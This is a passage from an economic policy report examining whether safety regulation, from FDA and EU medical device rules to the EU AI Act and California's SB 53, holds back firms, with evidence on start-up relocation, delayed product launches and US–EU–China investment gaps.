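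This is a competitive gap in the strict sense, because the pioneer faces a delay that its follower partly escapes. Stern also looked for the cause and found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but fell meaningfully once the FDA published objective guidelines for that type of device. The pioneer's extra delay apparently came from the regulator still learning how to evaluate the device. Small firms were less likely to be pioneers, as one would expect if long waits hurt them most, although they may also lack the money to develop a new type of device.

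*Regulating the Innovators*, by Parker Rogers, examines what happened when the FDA loosened the rules for a type of medical device by moving it into a lower regulatory class. Rogers used a difference-in-differences design to compare the types that moved with similar types that did not. After a move, companies produced more new technology, and better technology by his measures. The increase was strongest among small and inexperienced firms. More firms entered, and the prices of procedures that used the devices fell.

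Serious injuries and deaths did not measurably rise, and the rate of harm fell for some device types. Rogers suggests that lawsuits replaced some of the regulator's oversight, because federal approval protects makers of the highest-risk devices from many claims, and moving a device to a lower class removes that protection.

His study is the strongest evidence that approval rules hold small firms back. But the FDA chooses which device types to move to lighter rules, and it presumably moves the ones it has come to regard as safe. The study therefore shows that lighter rules helped where regulators already had years of experience with a device, and it is much weaker evidence about new kinds of products with no record.

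### The EU Medical Device Regulation

After a scandal over faulty breast implants, the EU tightened its medical device rules. It adopted the Medical Device Regulation in 2017 and applied it from May 2021. The regulation requires more clinical evidence than the old directives did, and every notified body had to reapply for permission to certify devices. Manufacturers also needed new certificates for devices that had been on sale for years.

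By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new law and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission. More than 21,000 certificates under the old law were due to expire by May 2024. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for existing devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on risk, as long as the manufacturer had applied in time. It did so because it lacked the capacity to apply the law on schedule, not because anyone had reassessed the law's costs and benefits. The EU later had the same problem with the AI Act's high-risk duties.

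The extension helped companies with products already on the market. It did not help start-ups with new devices, because a new device needs a certificate before its first sale. Those start-ups waited in the same queue as manufacturers renewing certificates. The health software founder who expected to wait a year for a notified body was in that position.

In a 2022 survey by MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' trade association, more than half of the companies planned to withdraw some devices, and about half said they had stopped or would stop treating the EU as their first choice for launching new ones. That would reverse American device makers' long habit of launching in Europe first.

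Both answers need caution because the association was campaigning to change the law and respondents were reporting plans. A withdrawal could mean retiring an old catheter that few hospitals buy or the only device for a rare condition in children. Launching first in America also harms European patients more than the manufacturer, as the drug lag once harmed Americans.

Europe's old system had drawbacks too. Thomas Hwang and colleagues (2016) followed new high-risk heart, bone and nerve devices and found that 27 percent of those launched first in Europe later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14 percent of those launched first in America. Europe may therefore have been better off without some of the launches it lost after 2021.

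### Why did a strict regulator and a leading industry go together?

The United States has had one of the most demanding drug regulators since 1962, and its drug industry has led the world for most of that time. People who doubt that safety rules cause competitive gaps often cite this record. It shows that strict approval doesn't have to ruin an industry, but it can't show that approval was harmless, because the industry might have been further ahead without it.

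The FDA's rules, like the AI Act's, depend on where a product is sold, so a Swiss company needs the same approval to sell in the US as one from New Jersey.

High prices explain why companies put up with the approval process. Americans pay two to three times as much for drugs as people in other countries, according to studies that Sertkaya and colleagues cite. A large market also makes it easier to recover the cost of trials. Pivotal trials costing $48 million come to about a tenth of one year's revenue for a drug that sells $500 million a year, but nearly a whole year's revenue for one that sells $50 million. A small country that applied the FDA's standards and didn't recognize foreign trials would probably see fewer drugs.

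But a Swiss company can sell at American prices too, so prices and market size explain why drugs are launched in America better than why so many are invented there. *Pharmaceutical Regulation and Incentives for Innovation in an International Perspective* (Dubois, 2025) reviews evidence that the rewards one country offers also encourage research elsewhere, and that countries can free-ride on research that others pay for.

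The benefits of public research money are more local. *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals* (2025) traced $187 billion in funding from the National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research agency, to 354 of the 356 drugs approved from 2010 to 2019. Foreign companies can read the published results, but the scientists the agency funds, their laboratories and the start-ups they create are mostly in America.

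The remaining explanation, which Peltzman raised in a footnote, is that approval itself creates trust. If doctors cannot tell good drugs from bad, an official certificate may raise demand for new drugs by more than it costs to obtain, and companies would then bring out more of them. After 1962 they brought out fewer. Sales data from Grabowski and colleagues also show no sign that greater trust led doctors to prescribe each new drug more. The 233 new drugs of 1957–61 together took 20 percent of the market, or about 0.09 percent each, while the 76 new drugs of 1967–71 took 5.5 percent, or about 0.07 percent each.

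Trust could still have effects that these figures don't measure, since it may build up over decades and protect a whole industry from the next scandal. This would be hard to test, because high prices, large research budgets and strict approval have coexisted in America for so long that no study can cleanly separate their effects.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Pivotal trials cost tens of millions of dollars per drug, far more than any estimate of compliance costs for a high-risk AI product. The drug evidence on delay applies mainly to the minority of AI products that need a notified body, especially medical software.

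A drug company also has a patent, so rivals cannot copy its compound while the FDA reviews it, and American law can restore some of the patent time lost to testing and review. An AI developer has no comparable protection, so a competitor with a similar model can take its customers during the wait. Anthropic released Fable 5 about two months after Mythos Preview, and a 16-month review of Mythos Preview would have lasted eight times as long as the gap between the two releases. If regulators applied drug-style approval to general-purpose models, the harm from delay could be far worse than the drug studies found, unless every competitor waited equally long.

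A drug trial also tests a fixed question, such as whether patients live longer on the drug than without it, and the compound stays the same afterwards. A general-purpose AI model has thousands of uses, so regulators have no similarly clear outcome to measure, and they would have to repeat their tests as the developer changes the model. Hospitals and insurers pay for drugs that do well in trials, but it is unclear how many buyers of hiring software would pay more for extensive technical documentation.

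Stern's finding applies to AI more easily than the others because it concerns how a regulator learns. The first firm to bring a new kind of product to a new kind of assessor bears the burden of the assessor learning how to evaluate it, and written guidelines shorten that process. Most of the AI Act's technical standards are still missing, so nearly every provider of a high-risk system is in that first firm's position for now.

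## Where firms move, invest and launch products

In the 2022 survey of European start-ups, 12 to 16 percent expected to give up AI or move it out of the EU because of the AI Act. Records of actual moves are better evidence than stated expectations of how much a rule burdens firms.

### Start-ups that left Europe

The most careful records cover years before any government regulated AI. *Essays on Finance and Entrepreneurship in a Global Venture Capital Landscape* (Weik, 2023) includes a study by Weik, Ann-Kristin Achleitner and Reiner Braun that traced 11,066 European start-ups that first received venture capital between 2000 and 2014. They reconstructed the companies' address histories by hand, because commercial databases overwrite the old address when a company moves. They found that 555 start-ups, or 5 percent, had moved their headquarters to another country, though the study gives the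 share as "about 6%". Of the movers, 86 percent went to the United States, and the median age at the move was three years.

The start-ups that moved were worth more on average than those that stayed. They accounted for 14 percent of the value of all the start-ups, measured when companies went public, and 17 percent in the final version of the study, according to *Venture Capital and the International Relocation of Startups published in Research Policy*, a notice from the authors' institute, CEFS. Movers that went public had on average 56 percent of their staff in the United States and 35 percent in their home country, while companies that stayed had 92 percent of their staff at home.

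Weik and his co-authors link many of these moves to investors. When an American fund joined a start-up's first financing round, the start-up's chance of later moving rose by about ten percentage points. In 2009, for example, several American funds offered money to Zendesk, a software company founded in Copenhagen in 2007, on condition that its three founders move, and they did. When Zendesk went public in 2014, 339 of its 473 employees worked in the United States.

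The link might run the other way, since a founder who already wants to move has a reason to look for American money. To check, the researchers matched start-ups that had foreign investors with start-ups that had none but were similar in business progress, intellectual property, American focus and earlier fundraising. The estimate for American funds barely changed, at 11 points. Moves were no more common than usual in the years before a foreign investment, peaked in the year of the investment and then tapered off. This pattern would not appear if start-ups moved first and found investors later, but it would appear if founders decided on both in the same year. The paper treats ten points as an upper limit.

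Access to money seems to have mattered more than customers or taxes in start-ups' decisions to move. American investment raised the chance of a move by 17 percentage points among start-ups without revenue and by 7 points among those with revenue. The size of the home market made no clear difference. Start-ups with Californian investors tended to move to California rather than Delaware, where many companies incorporate for legal and tax reasons.

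In a separate chapter, Weik found that start-ups that moved to America raised much more capital and grew larger, but for many years their revenue was no higher and their losses were bigger. They were not significantly more likely to go public or be acquired. Because the most promising start-ups are the ones that move, he treats these differences as an upper limit on what America offers and Europe lacks. He concludes that Europe mainly lacks venture capital, but he did not test the effect of regulation separately.

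Newer counts give lower rates.

| Source | Firms counted | Share that moved |
|---|---|---|
| Weik | European, first venture capital in 2000–2014 | 5% |
| Domnick and colleagues | European, with venture capital | 3.3–4.3% |
| Domnick and colleagues | Comparable European firms without venture capital | 0.3–0.5% |
| *The new argonauts* | About 77,000 firms with venture capital in many countries | 1.4% |
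| Draghi | EU scale-ups, meaning start-ups that have begun to grow fast | About 10% |

The second and third rows come from *New evidence on startup relocation* (Domnick, Compano and colleagues, 2026), published by the European Commission's research service. These rows do not show that fewer firms leave now than before, because the researchers may have defined a move differently and followed firms for a different length of time. Draghi's figure, which the European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2025) repeats, is higher partly because it leaves out the many start-ups that never grow. *The new argonauts* found that firms moved to places with more investors and that their existing investors were the best predictor of where they went.

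Domnick and colleagues also found that 97 percent of the firms that moved kept some operations in their home country, and that only about three-quarters of the chief executives moved. This is consistent with Weik's finding about jobs, since a company with a third of its staff in Denmark has still only partly moved. Michiel Scheffer, who heads the EU's main fund for innovative start-ups, told Science|Business that there were "a lot of urban legends" about start-ups leaving Europe.

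Founders cite regulation as one of several reasons for moving. Portugal Global's *Why innovative startups and scaleups relocate from the EU* summarises interviews in which founders asked for more innovation-friendly rules, more growth capital and better conditions for foreign talent. Some said American investors had triggered the move.

None of these counts separates AI companies from the rest. Domnick and colleagues found higher relocation rates among firms with few physical assets than among manufacturers, so AI software firms probably move more often than the average start-up. Founders can also base their companies outside the EU from the start. *European AI report 2026* (Dealroom and Prosus, 2026) counts about 1,700 venture-backed AI start-ups in London. They raised $7.1 billion in 2025, far more than those in any other European city. London is outside the EU, but it was Europe's largest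 start-up hub long before the AI Act, and its companies must follow the Act to sell in the EU.

A fall in relocation may not be good news, because it can happen when start-ups lose investors. Jia and colleagues found that after the GDPR, American funds made fewer European investments without a local partner. If one in ten first-round deals by American funds leads to a move, then 20 lost deals mean two fewer moves.

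### The exodus that California was warned about

In August 2024 OpenAI (2024) wrote to state senator Scott Wiener that his bill, SB 1047, would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". OpenAI also quoted Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. A coalition letter published by the trade association CCIA (2024) predicted that investment would go to other technology hubs in America and abroad, costing the state tens of millions of dollars in taxes. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, made a similar prediction in a piece headlined *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*.

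Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. The start-up investor Y Combinator and a group of companies argued that firms outside California would not face the bill's thresholds, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Wiener said the bill applied to any company operating in California, wherever it had its headquarters. If he was right, moving its headquarters to Texas would not by itself have exempted a developer.

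Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so nobody can check those predictions. Its milder successor, SB 53, drew fewer warnings. On 12 August 2025 the Consumer Technology Association (2025) told Newsom that the bill's requirement for outside audits would "drive innovation out of California". Legislators dropped the audit requirement before passing the bill. The California Assembly's analysis from September 2025 lists Anthropic among the supporters, and the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group among the opponents. OpenAI (2025) had also changed its approach, asking Newsom in August 2025 to align state rules with the EU's code of practice, which it intended to sign and which it said already contained similar requirements.

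The leading developers have expanded in California since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Anthropic grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in late September 2026 (Kaufman 2026, *San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk*). Not all of them work in California, but the company now has nearly a million square feet in San Francisco's Financial District, including a building on a 13-year lease that it will move into during 2027. OpenAI took 115,000 square feet in the same district in November for its hardware venture with the designer Jony Ive (Maxwell 2026, *OpenAI and Jony Ive Expand AI Hardware Venture*). It also signed one of the largest leases in Silicon Valley in the second quarter (Neely 2026, *This time, San Francisco's office boom is flowing south*).

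The wider market moved the same way. The Real Deal's *SF office leasing activity rides AI wave to near 30-year high* (2026) reported in June that tenants had leased about 6.4 million square feet in San Francisco so far that year, mainly because of AI start-ups with plenty of venture capital. Dina's *AI is now nearly half of US tech office demand* (2026) reported that AI companies accounted for 46 percent of national demand for technology offices by July, and that a single San Francisco district had a quarter of that. Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public.

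These figures are evidence against the claim that SB 53 drove developers out. They are weak evidence about stricter laws, because SB 53 costs a company of Anthropic's size next to nothing and nobody had much reason to leave. They also come from a boom, when a rule could slow growth without causing a visible decline. Office space in San Francisco was also easy to find, with 26.8 percent still vacant in the data Kaufman cites. The law's main duties don't apply to small developers, who would have been the first to feel a fixed cost.

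### Studies of the AI Act itself

Few researchers have measured the AI Act's effect on firms. Nearly all of them start from April 2021, when the Commission published its draft, so they are studying how people reacted to a proposal.

One way to do this is an event study of share prices. The researcher first works out how a share normally moves with the market and then looks at what is left over on the day of the news:

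abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

The researcher estimates a and b from the share's earlier behaviour. If a is zero and b is 1.2, and the market rises 1 percent, the share should rise 1.2 percent. If the share rises 2 percent instead, the researcher attributes the extra 0.8 percent, called the abnormal return, to the news.

*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, applies this method to the April 2021 proposal. Companies with both a deeper EU presence and faster AI hiring earned higher returns when the proposal was announced. The difference was larger for high-risk AI and for firms that had dealt with similar compliance before, and neither firm size nor lobbying explained it. The paper's explanation is that the Act made experience with European regulators more valuable. Firms with this experience later earned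 a larger share of their revenue in the EU if their competitors had less presence there.

If that reading is right, the Act creates a competitive gap that favours companies already established in Europe over outsiders, the reverse of what Draghi and others fear. But the study only compares firms with one another, so the result would look the same if AI companies with a strong European presence had lost 1 percent of their value and the rest had lost 2 percent. The study also cannot cover start-ups, which have no share price, and the 2021 draft did not yet contain the duties on general-purpose models.

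*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) builds daily measures of news about seven kinds of AI risk and tests whether investors demand a higher return on American shares that are sensitive to them. Peaks in the news coincide with the passage of the AI Act, American executive orders, state laws and companies' voluntary commitments, so the measures cannot isolate the effect of any single law.

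The postponement of the high-risk duties would make a better test than the original proposal did. If those duties are expensive, shares in listed companies that make high-risk products should have risen when investors learned of the delay. No study appears to have tested this yet, or to have measured how shares responded to the Act's passage or the start of enforcement. A study of the delay would need to choose its date carefully, because the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 and investors had months to anticipate the final vote.

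There is little evidence on venture funding either. Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, used six years of health care data to compare approvals of AI medical devices, patent filings and venture capital for health AI companies before and after the draft AI Act appeared. They found no sustained, statistically significant change, except that one data source, from the OECD, showed a difference in averages between EU and non-EU countries. The EU's stricter medical device law began to apply in May 2021, a month after the draft appeared, so a fall would have been hard to attribute to the AI Act. The absence of a detected fall is mildly reassuring, but six years may be too short to reveal a modest effect.

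Tomić and Dragičević looked for harm in patents. Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, compared applications for AI patents at the European Patent Office in 2021 with the yearly average for 2016–20:

| | All AI patents | High-quality AI patents |
|---|---|---|
| EU | +97.9% | +126.7% |
| United States | +78.6% | +104.9% |
| Rest of the world | +102.3% | not given |

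The EU outgrew the United States on both measures. However, the "after" period is a single year in which the Act was only a draft, and patents nearly doubled everywhere because the field was growing. In a stricter test, the researchers compared the EU with a "synthetic EU", a weighted mix of the United States, Britain, South Korea and Switzerland that had tracked the EU before 2021. The real EU ended up 3.8 percentage points ahead. But when they repeated the test for 11 other countries that had no AI Act, the EU's result ranked seventh of the 12, so chance could easily have produced it.

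They also tested the claim that European talent leaves for America, and reported a net flow in the other direction. In 2022, EU companies filed 98 AI patents invented by Americans, while American companies filed 77 invented by Europeans. These figures show who employs whom across the Atlantic but not whether anyone moved, since a German company may, for example, run a laboratory in California. The difference also shrank from 47 patents in 2018 to 22 in 2022.

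By one estimate, regulation explains only about 2 percent of the gap between European and American research spending. The estimate uses an OECD index of general product market regulation for 2005 to 2023, before the AI Act became law, so it does not measure the Act's effects.

The number of new companies is the evidence that points most clearly to harm. In Crunchbase records of more than 55,000 AI start-ups from 2005 to 2023, the number founded in the EU fell significantly relative to the United States after April 2021. Expected compliance costs may have put founders off, but the American boom that followed ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 could also explain the relative fall. Separating the two explanations would require comparing high-risk with other AI products in both places, as the GDPR research suggests.

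### Products that reached Europe late

Executives often point to products that Europeans received late or not at all. Tomić and Dragičević mention that Elon Musk blamed the GDPR for limiting the data his company X could use to train AI in the EU, and that Meta and Apple made similar complaints. The companies' own announcements give the dates of six well-known cases.

| Product | First release | EU release | Delay | Law the company or regulator named |
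|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | Nearly 4 months | GDPR |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months | None |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | GDPR |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 image models | September 2024 | Licence excluded EU companies | Withheld | Mainly GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | End of March 2025 | 5 months | Digital Markets Act |
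| OpenAI's video tool Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months | None |

All six came out before August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. The Irish data protection authority delayed Bard and Meta's assistant over questions about personal data. Apple objected to the Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest platforms open their systems to rivals and is not about AI safety. Meta also complained that European regulation was unpredictable, a complaint that may have covered the AI Act. FII Institute's *Politics is local but AI is everywhere* attributes the withheld open models to the AI Act, but Meta said it was worried about whether it could lawfully train on Europeans' data.

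Law does not fully explain every delayed launch in Europe. Apple added French, German and Italian to its AI features in the same update that brought those features to European iPhones, so even without a legal delay, many Europeans would have had to wait or use English. Britain, which has neither an AI Act nor a Digital Markets Act, got Sora as late as the EU did.

By GovAI's count, developers delayed or withheld 11 percent of releases in the EU and 7 percent in Britain. Laws found only in the EU might explain the difference of four percentage points. The other seven points are as likely to reflect data protection law, which Britain inherited from the EU, or companies' habit of launching at home first.

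Delays like these hurt European users and the firms that build on American models, but they may help European developers, who face one fewer competitor for a few months. Google's rivals in the EU, including any European ones, had nearly four months without competition from Bard. The five products that did reach the EU were at most 18 months late, so their delays could create a lasting gap only if customers chose another product in the meantime and never switched back, and no one has measured how many did.

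Europeans also lost access to an AI model, Fable 5, for 19 days in June 2026, when US export controls took it offline for all customers. GlobalCapital's *Europe must bolster capital markets in response to US AI interventions* cited this as a reason for Europe to finance its own AI companies.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country until 28 April. Because the ban came without warning and covered only one country, economists could use it to study what happens when people suddenly lose an AI tool.

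*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares the hourly output of programmers in Italy and other European countries, using data on more than 8,000 professional users of the code-sharing site GitHub. Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days of Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered, while more Italians began to use tools that get around internet blocks.

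A year later, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) reported a different result. Using daily data on more than 36,000 users, it found that the ban had no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, though they did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two business days of the ban, possibly because they had been spending time on ChatGPT's wrong answers. The paper cites an experiment in which people who used ChatGPT took longer on tasks beyond its abilities.

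*Beyond Code* (2025) studies the same ban but reaches a different answer. It compares programmers in Italy with those in France and Portugal week by week, during and after the ban, and estimates that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by about 6 percent. Two days of activity can give a different answer from several weeks of it, and both studies rely on where GitHub users say they live. Together, they suggest that a month without ChatGPT in 2023 reduced programmers' output by at most a few percent, and that the first estimate of a 50 percent loss was far too high.

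A similar ban today would probably do much more economic damage. In March 2023, ChatGPT was four months old, and programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a separate AI tool for completing code. AI agents now write most of the code at some leading companies. The ban is also a poor guide to the effects of safety rules, which usually make a product more expensive or delay it and seldom remove it. It is useful as a warning about method, because the same researchers got very different answers when they studied it with a larger sample.

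### Few moves and missing firms

Even a good study of relocation would have trouble detecting an effect of the AI Act. If researchers followed 1,000 start-ups that make high-risk AI, and 4 percent would move abroad without the Act, they would expect 40 moves, but chance alone could easily produce between 28 and 52. If the Act raised the number by a quarter, to 50, they could not distinguish the increase from chance. Finding 1,000 such start-ups may also be hard, because the Commission expects a few thousand companies to develop high-risk AI, and only some of them are young firms with venture capital.

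Weik included only start-ups first funded in or before 2014 so that he could follow each one for at least six years. A comparable study of start-ups first funded in 2028, the first full year of the high-risk duties for hiring and credit software, could not finish before 2034.

The moves that researchers observe have several causes at once. A founder who moves to San Francisco may want an American investor, American customers, better-paid engineers and less paperwork, but a database records only the new address. Interviews can reveal the reasons, but founders may blame a government for a move their investors demanded.

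Relocation studies miss the harm to the firms most likely to suffer. The founder who cancelled software to forecast hospitals' demand for blood stayed in Europe, so these studies count the company as one that did not leave. A Spanish engineer who founds a company in Delaware from the start has not relocated it. Someone who reads the AI Act and keeps a salaried job instead of starting a company has no company to count. Researchers can estimate how many such people there are only by comparing the number of new firms with the number there would have been without the Act, and the estimate depends entirely on how well they choose that comparison.

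## Comparing the United States, Europe and China

When politicians argue about compliance costs, they usually point out that the United States has few AI rules and most of the leading AI companies, while Europe has many rules and hardly any such companies. This comparison cannot show whether the rules explain Europe's shortage of companies. China also complicates it, because Chinese developers work under strict rules and trail the Americans by only months.

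### The size of the gap

| | United States | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models released in 2025 | 50 | 2 | 30 |
| Developers with a model above 10^25 operations, mid-2025 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Private AI investment in 2025 | $285.9 billion | $20.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Growth in that investment since 2024 | 160% | 7% | 32% |
| Investment in all software in 2024 | Over €350 billion | €110 billion (EU) | €60 billion |
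| Share of AI computing power | 72–75% | Under 5% (EU) | 10–15% |

The counts of notable models and the investment totals come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. Its figures for Europe include Britain, which released one of the two European models and attracted $5.9 billion of the investment. The other model, from France, was the EU's only notable model in 2025.

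The research group Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand and keeps adding older ones, so counts from different editions don't match. Stanford HAI reports that, on the updated data, releases fell in every major region. Comparing the new counts with the 2025 edition's figures for 2024, which were 40 models for the United States, 15 for China and three for Europe, would wrongly suggest that American and Chinese output jumped.

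Epoch AI identified 33 models from 12 developers above the 10^25 threshold, at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. American companies made 26 of them, Chinese companies four, France's Mistral two and Saudi Aramco one. The newest models date from about mid-2025. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models also passed the threshold.

Estimates of computing power depend on what researchers count. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's May 2025 count, which covered only large clusters of chips, put China's share at 15 percent. The EU's share comes from *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart by the bank MUFG, and is only a rough guide. The software figures are from *Europe's position in the global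 AI landscape* (Revoltella, Weiss and Wolski, 2026).

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI's capability score, which combines many tests. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. Three months later, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that sold for far less than its American rivals.

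The same gap looks smaller as a percentage, though a lead of a few percent can still take months to make up. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent in Stanford's index.

Epoch AI's scores also allow a rough estimate for Europe. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 134.9, about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. DeepSeek-R1 had scored 139.3 in January 2025. By this measure, Mistral was more than six months behind American developers and also behind at least one Chinese developer, but the estimate rests on one model and has a wide margin of error.

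### The case that regulation holds Europe back

Draghi's 2024 report found that American companies had developed about 70 percent of foundation (general-purpose) models since 2017. He blames regulation, among other things. In September 2025 he asked the EU to suspend the AI Act's high-risk duties until it better understood their drawbacks, and he criticised the GDPR for making data 20 percent more expensive, which means a far smaller rise in production costs.

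Silicon Continent, a newsletter on European economic policy, goes further and predicts that the AI Act and the GDPR will make Europe miss the AI transformation altogether. Its best example is an American entrepreneur, whose software adapts lessons to each pupil, who said he would stay out of Europe because his product would soon be illegal there. Most of the product would be legal, but the Act would classify it as high-risk because it evaluates learning and steers teaching. The Act bans inferring pupils' emotions, which rules out one feature.

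If the developer stays out of Europe, European pupils lose a product and European developers lose a competitor, though those developers must meet the same duties to sell at home. The example is therefore good evidence that the duties harm users, but it does little to explain why Europe has so few AI companies.

Silicon Continent also explains why the EU writes so many rules. The EU's budget is about 1 percent of its members' income, so officials who want to achieve something have to legislate. The small budget also suggests a competing explanation for Europe's position, that the EU cannot spend on the scale of the United States or China.

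In *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus*, written for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Martens (2025) attributes a delay of nearly a year for several advanced models in the EU to uncertainty, and explicitly not to compliance costs. The uncertainty arose because Europe's 27 national data protection authorities disagreed over whether developers could train models on public social media posts. Martens expects the AI Act to prolong it, because the Commission must still write many guidelines and some will be out of date when it approves them.

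### The case that other causes matter more

Anu Bradford, who named the Brussels effect, argued in a 2024 law review article that the choice between digital regulation and innovation is a false one. She traces Europe's shortage of large technology companies to other institutions:

- **Capital markets:** European start-ups find it harder to raise very large sums.
- **Bankruptcy law:** Founders who may carry a failed company's debts for years have reason not to start one.
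- **Immigration:** The United States has drawn more of the world's engineers and founders.
- **Labour rules:** Where dismissals are expensive, companies hesitate to hire for projects that will probably fail.

Three of these four are also matters of law, so Bradford and Draghi could agree that European laws hold companies back and disagree only about which ones. The relocation studies fit her account of capital, since start-ups tended to move after American funds invested in them. Stanford HAI finds that 89 percent fewer AI specialists now move to the United States than in 2017, so the immigration advantage may be shrinking.

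In an earlier Bruegel paper, Martens (2024) argued that catching up with the largest American computing centres already cost too much for EU budgets, and that Europe also lacked the surrounding businesses through which a frontier developer could sell. China has such businesses, including Alibaba, which earns most of its money outside AI models. Alibaba released 11 notable models in 2025, more than five times as many as all of Europe.

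Bruegel's *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026) finds no convincing evidence that protecting fundamental rights explains Europe's weak AI markets. It points instead to finance, industrial electricity prices more than double China's, and Europe's long-standing specialisation in industries such as cars. It also accepts that regulation can burden small companies disproportionately.

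A look beyond the three big economies supports part of this argument. The following table divides Stanford HAI's investment figures by population.

| Country | In the EU? | Private AI investment in 2025 | Per person, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | $285.9 billion | $840 |
| Israel | No | $3.6 billion | $360 |
| Canada | No | $4.3 billion | $100 |
| Belgium | Yes | $1.2 billion | $100 |
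| Sweden | Yes | $1.0 billion | $90 |
| Britain | No | $5.9 billion | $85 |
| France | Yes | $4.4 billion | $65 |
| Germany | Yes | $3.9 billion | $45 |
| Japan | No | $1.1 billion | $10 |

Britain, Canada and Japan had no law like the AI Act in force in 2025, yet their investment levels were much closer to those of EU members than to that of the United States. One or two deals can determine a small country's figure, and the list leaves out Italy and Spain because it covers only countries that attracted nearly $1 billion or more. Still, being outside the AI Act clearly does not bring a country close to American levels of investment.

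### How much of the gap came first?

A law cannot have caused the part of Europe's lag that existed before it. Bruegel reports that the EU accounted for 22 percent of the world's high-tech research spending in 2003 and the United States for 55 percent. By 2013, five years before the GDPR applied, the shares were 18 and 53 percent, so the American lead had grown from 2.5-fold to 2.9-fold.

Two other long-run figures don't show how much of the EU's productivity decline relative to the United States came before the GDPR, because both cover periods that start long before it and end after it. *Seizing the AI Opportunity* (2026), from the German internet industry association eco, notes that EU labour productivity has fallen from about 95 percent of the American level thirty years ago to below 80 percent now. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* cites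 Draghi's finding that the technology sector explains about two-thirds of the productivity gap since 2000.

The AI Act probably came too late to have created Europe's gap. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all trained models using more than 10^25 operations before the Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties on such models began a year later. The Commission's 2021 draft may have discouraged some founders earlier, but it did not cover general-purpose models.

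The GDPR is harder to rule out as a cause of Europe's lag. Nearly all the competition to build large language models came after the law took effect in May 2018, so Europe's position in 2003 or 2013 cannot show how it would have done without the law. The GDPR studies found fewer venture deals and less stored data, and either could have slowed a European AI company.

Private AI investment in the United States was 5.6 times Europe's in 2024 and 13.7 times Europe's in 2025. The AI Act could have helped widen the gap, since duties under it began in August 2025. But over the same year the American lead over China, which has no AI Act, also grew, from about 12-fold to 23-fold. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round alone was nearly twice Europe's total for 2025.

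Investment grew 7 percent in Europe and 32 percent in China in 2025, so Europe's investment fell by about a fifth relative to China's. That decline includes any effect of the AI Act, along with every other difference between the two economies that year. Adding or removing one large deal could change the figure considerably.

### Does the AI Act help China catch up with America?

Mueller's former arguments concerned European firms. In September 2026 his think tank, ITIF, published a different claim about the Act. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, argues that it weakens the United States against China:

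1. American firms supply most of Europe's AI, so they bear most of the compliance cost.
2. Fines depend on worldwide revenue, which exposes large American companies to enormous penalties.
3. Chinese firms sell little in Europe and so pay little.
4. American firms will therefore have less to invest, and China will catch up.

American companies dominate the European market. They get more than 95 percent of European chatbot traffic, and Palantir sells software to police in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. But bearing a large share of the total compliance cost doesn't put them at a disadvantage if they also earn a large share of the revenue. Since much of the cost is fixed, Google pays less for compliance per euro of European sales than Mistral. Nagrath also counts the high-risk duties, which don't start until December 2027.

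The point about fines is arithmetically correct. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year and projected AI revenue of $13 billion. The maximum fine of 7 percent would be $19.7 billion, which exceeds that projected AI revenue. But that maximum applies to banned practices such as social scoring. The ceiling for breaches of general-purpose model duties is 3 percent, or about $8.5 billion for Microsoft.

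A company that obeys the law pays neither sum. The risk of an accidental violation is a real cost, but its size depends on how regulators enforce the law. The published GDPR fines that Demirer and colleagues collected totaled just over €3 billion. The Commission gained the power to fine model developers only seven weeks before Nagrath's article appeared. The rule on worldwide revenue would also apply to Alibaba or ByteDance.

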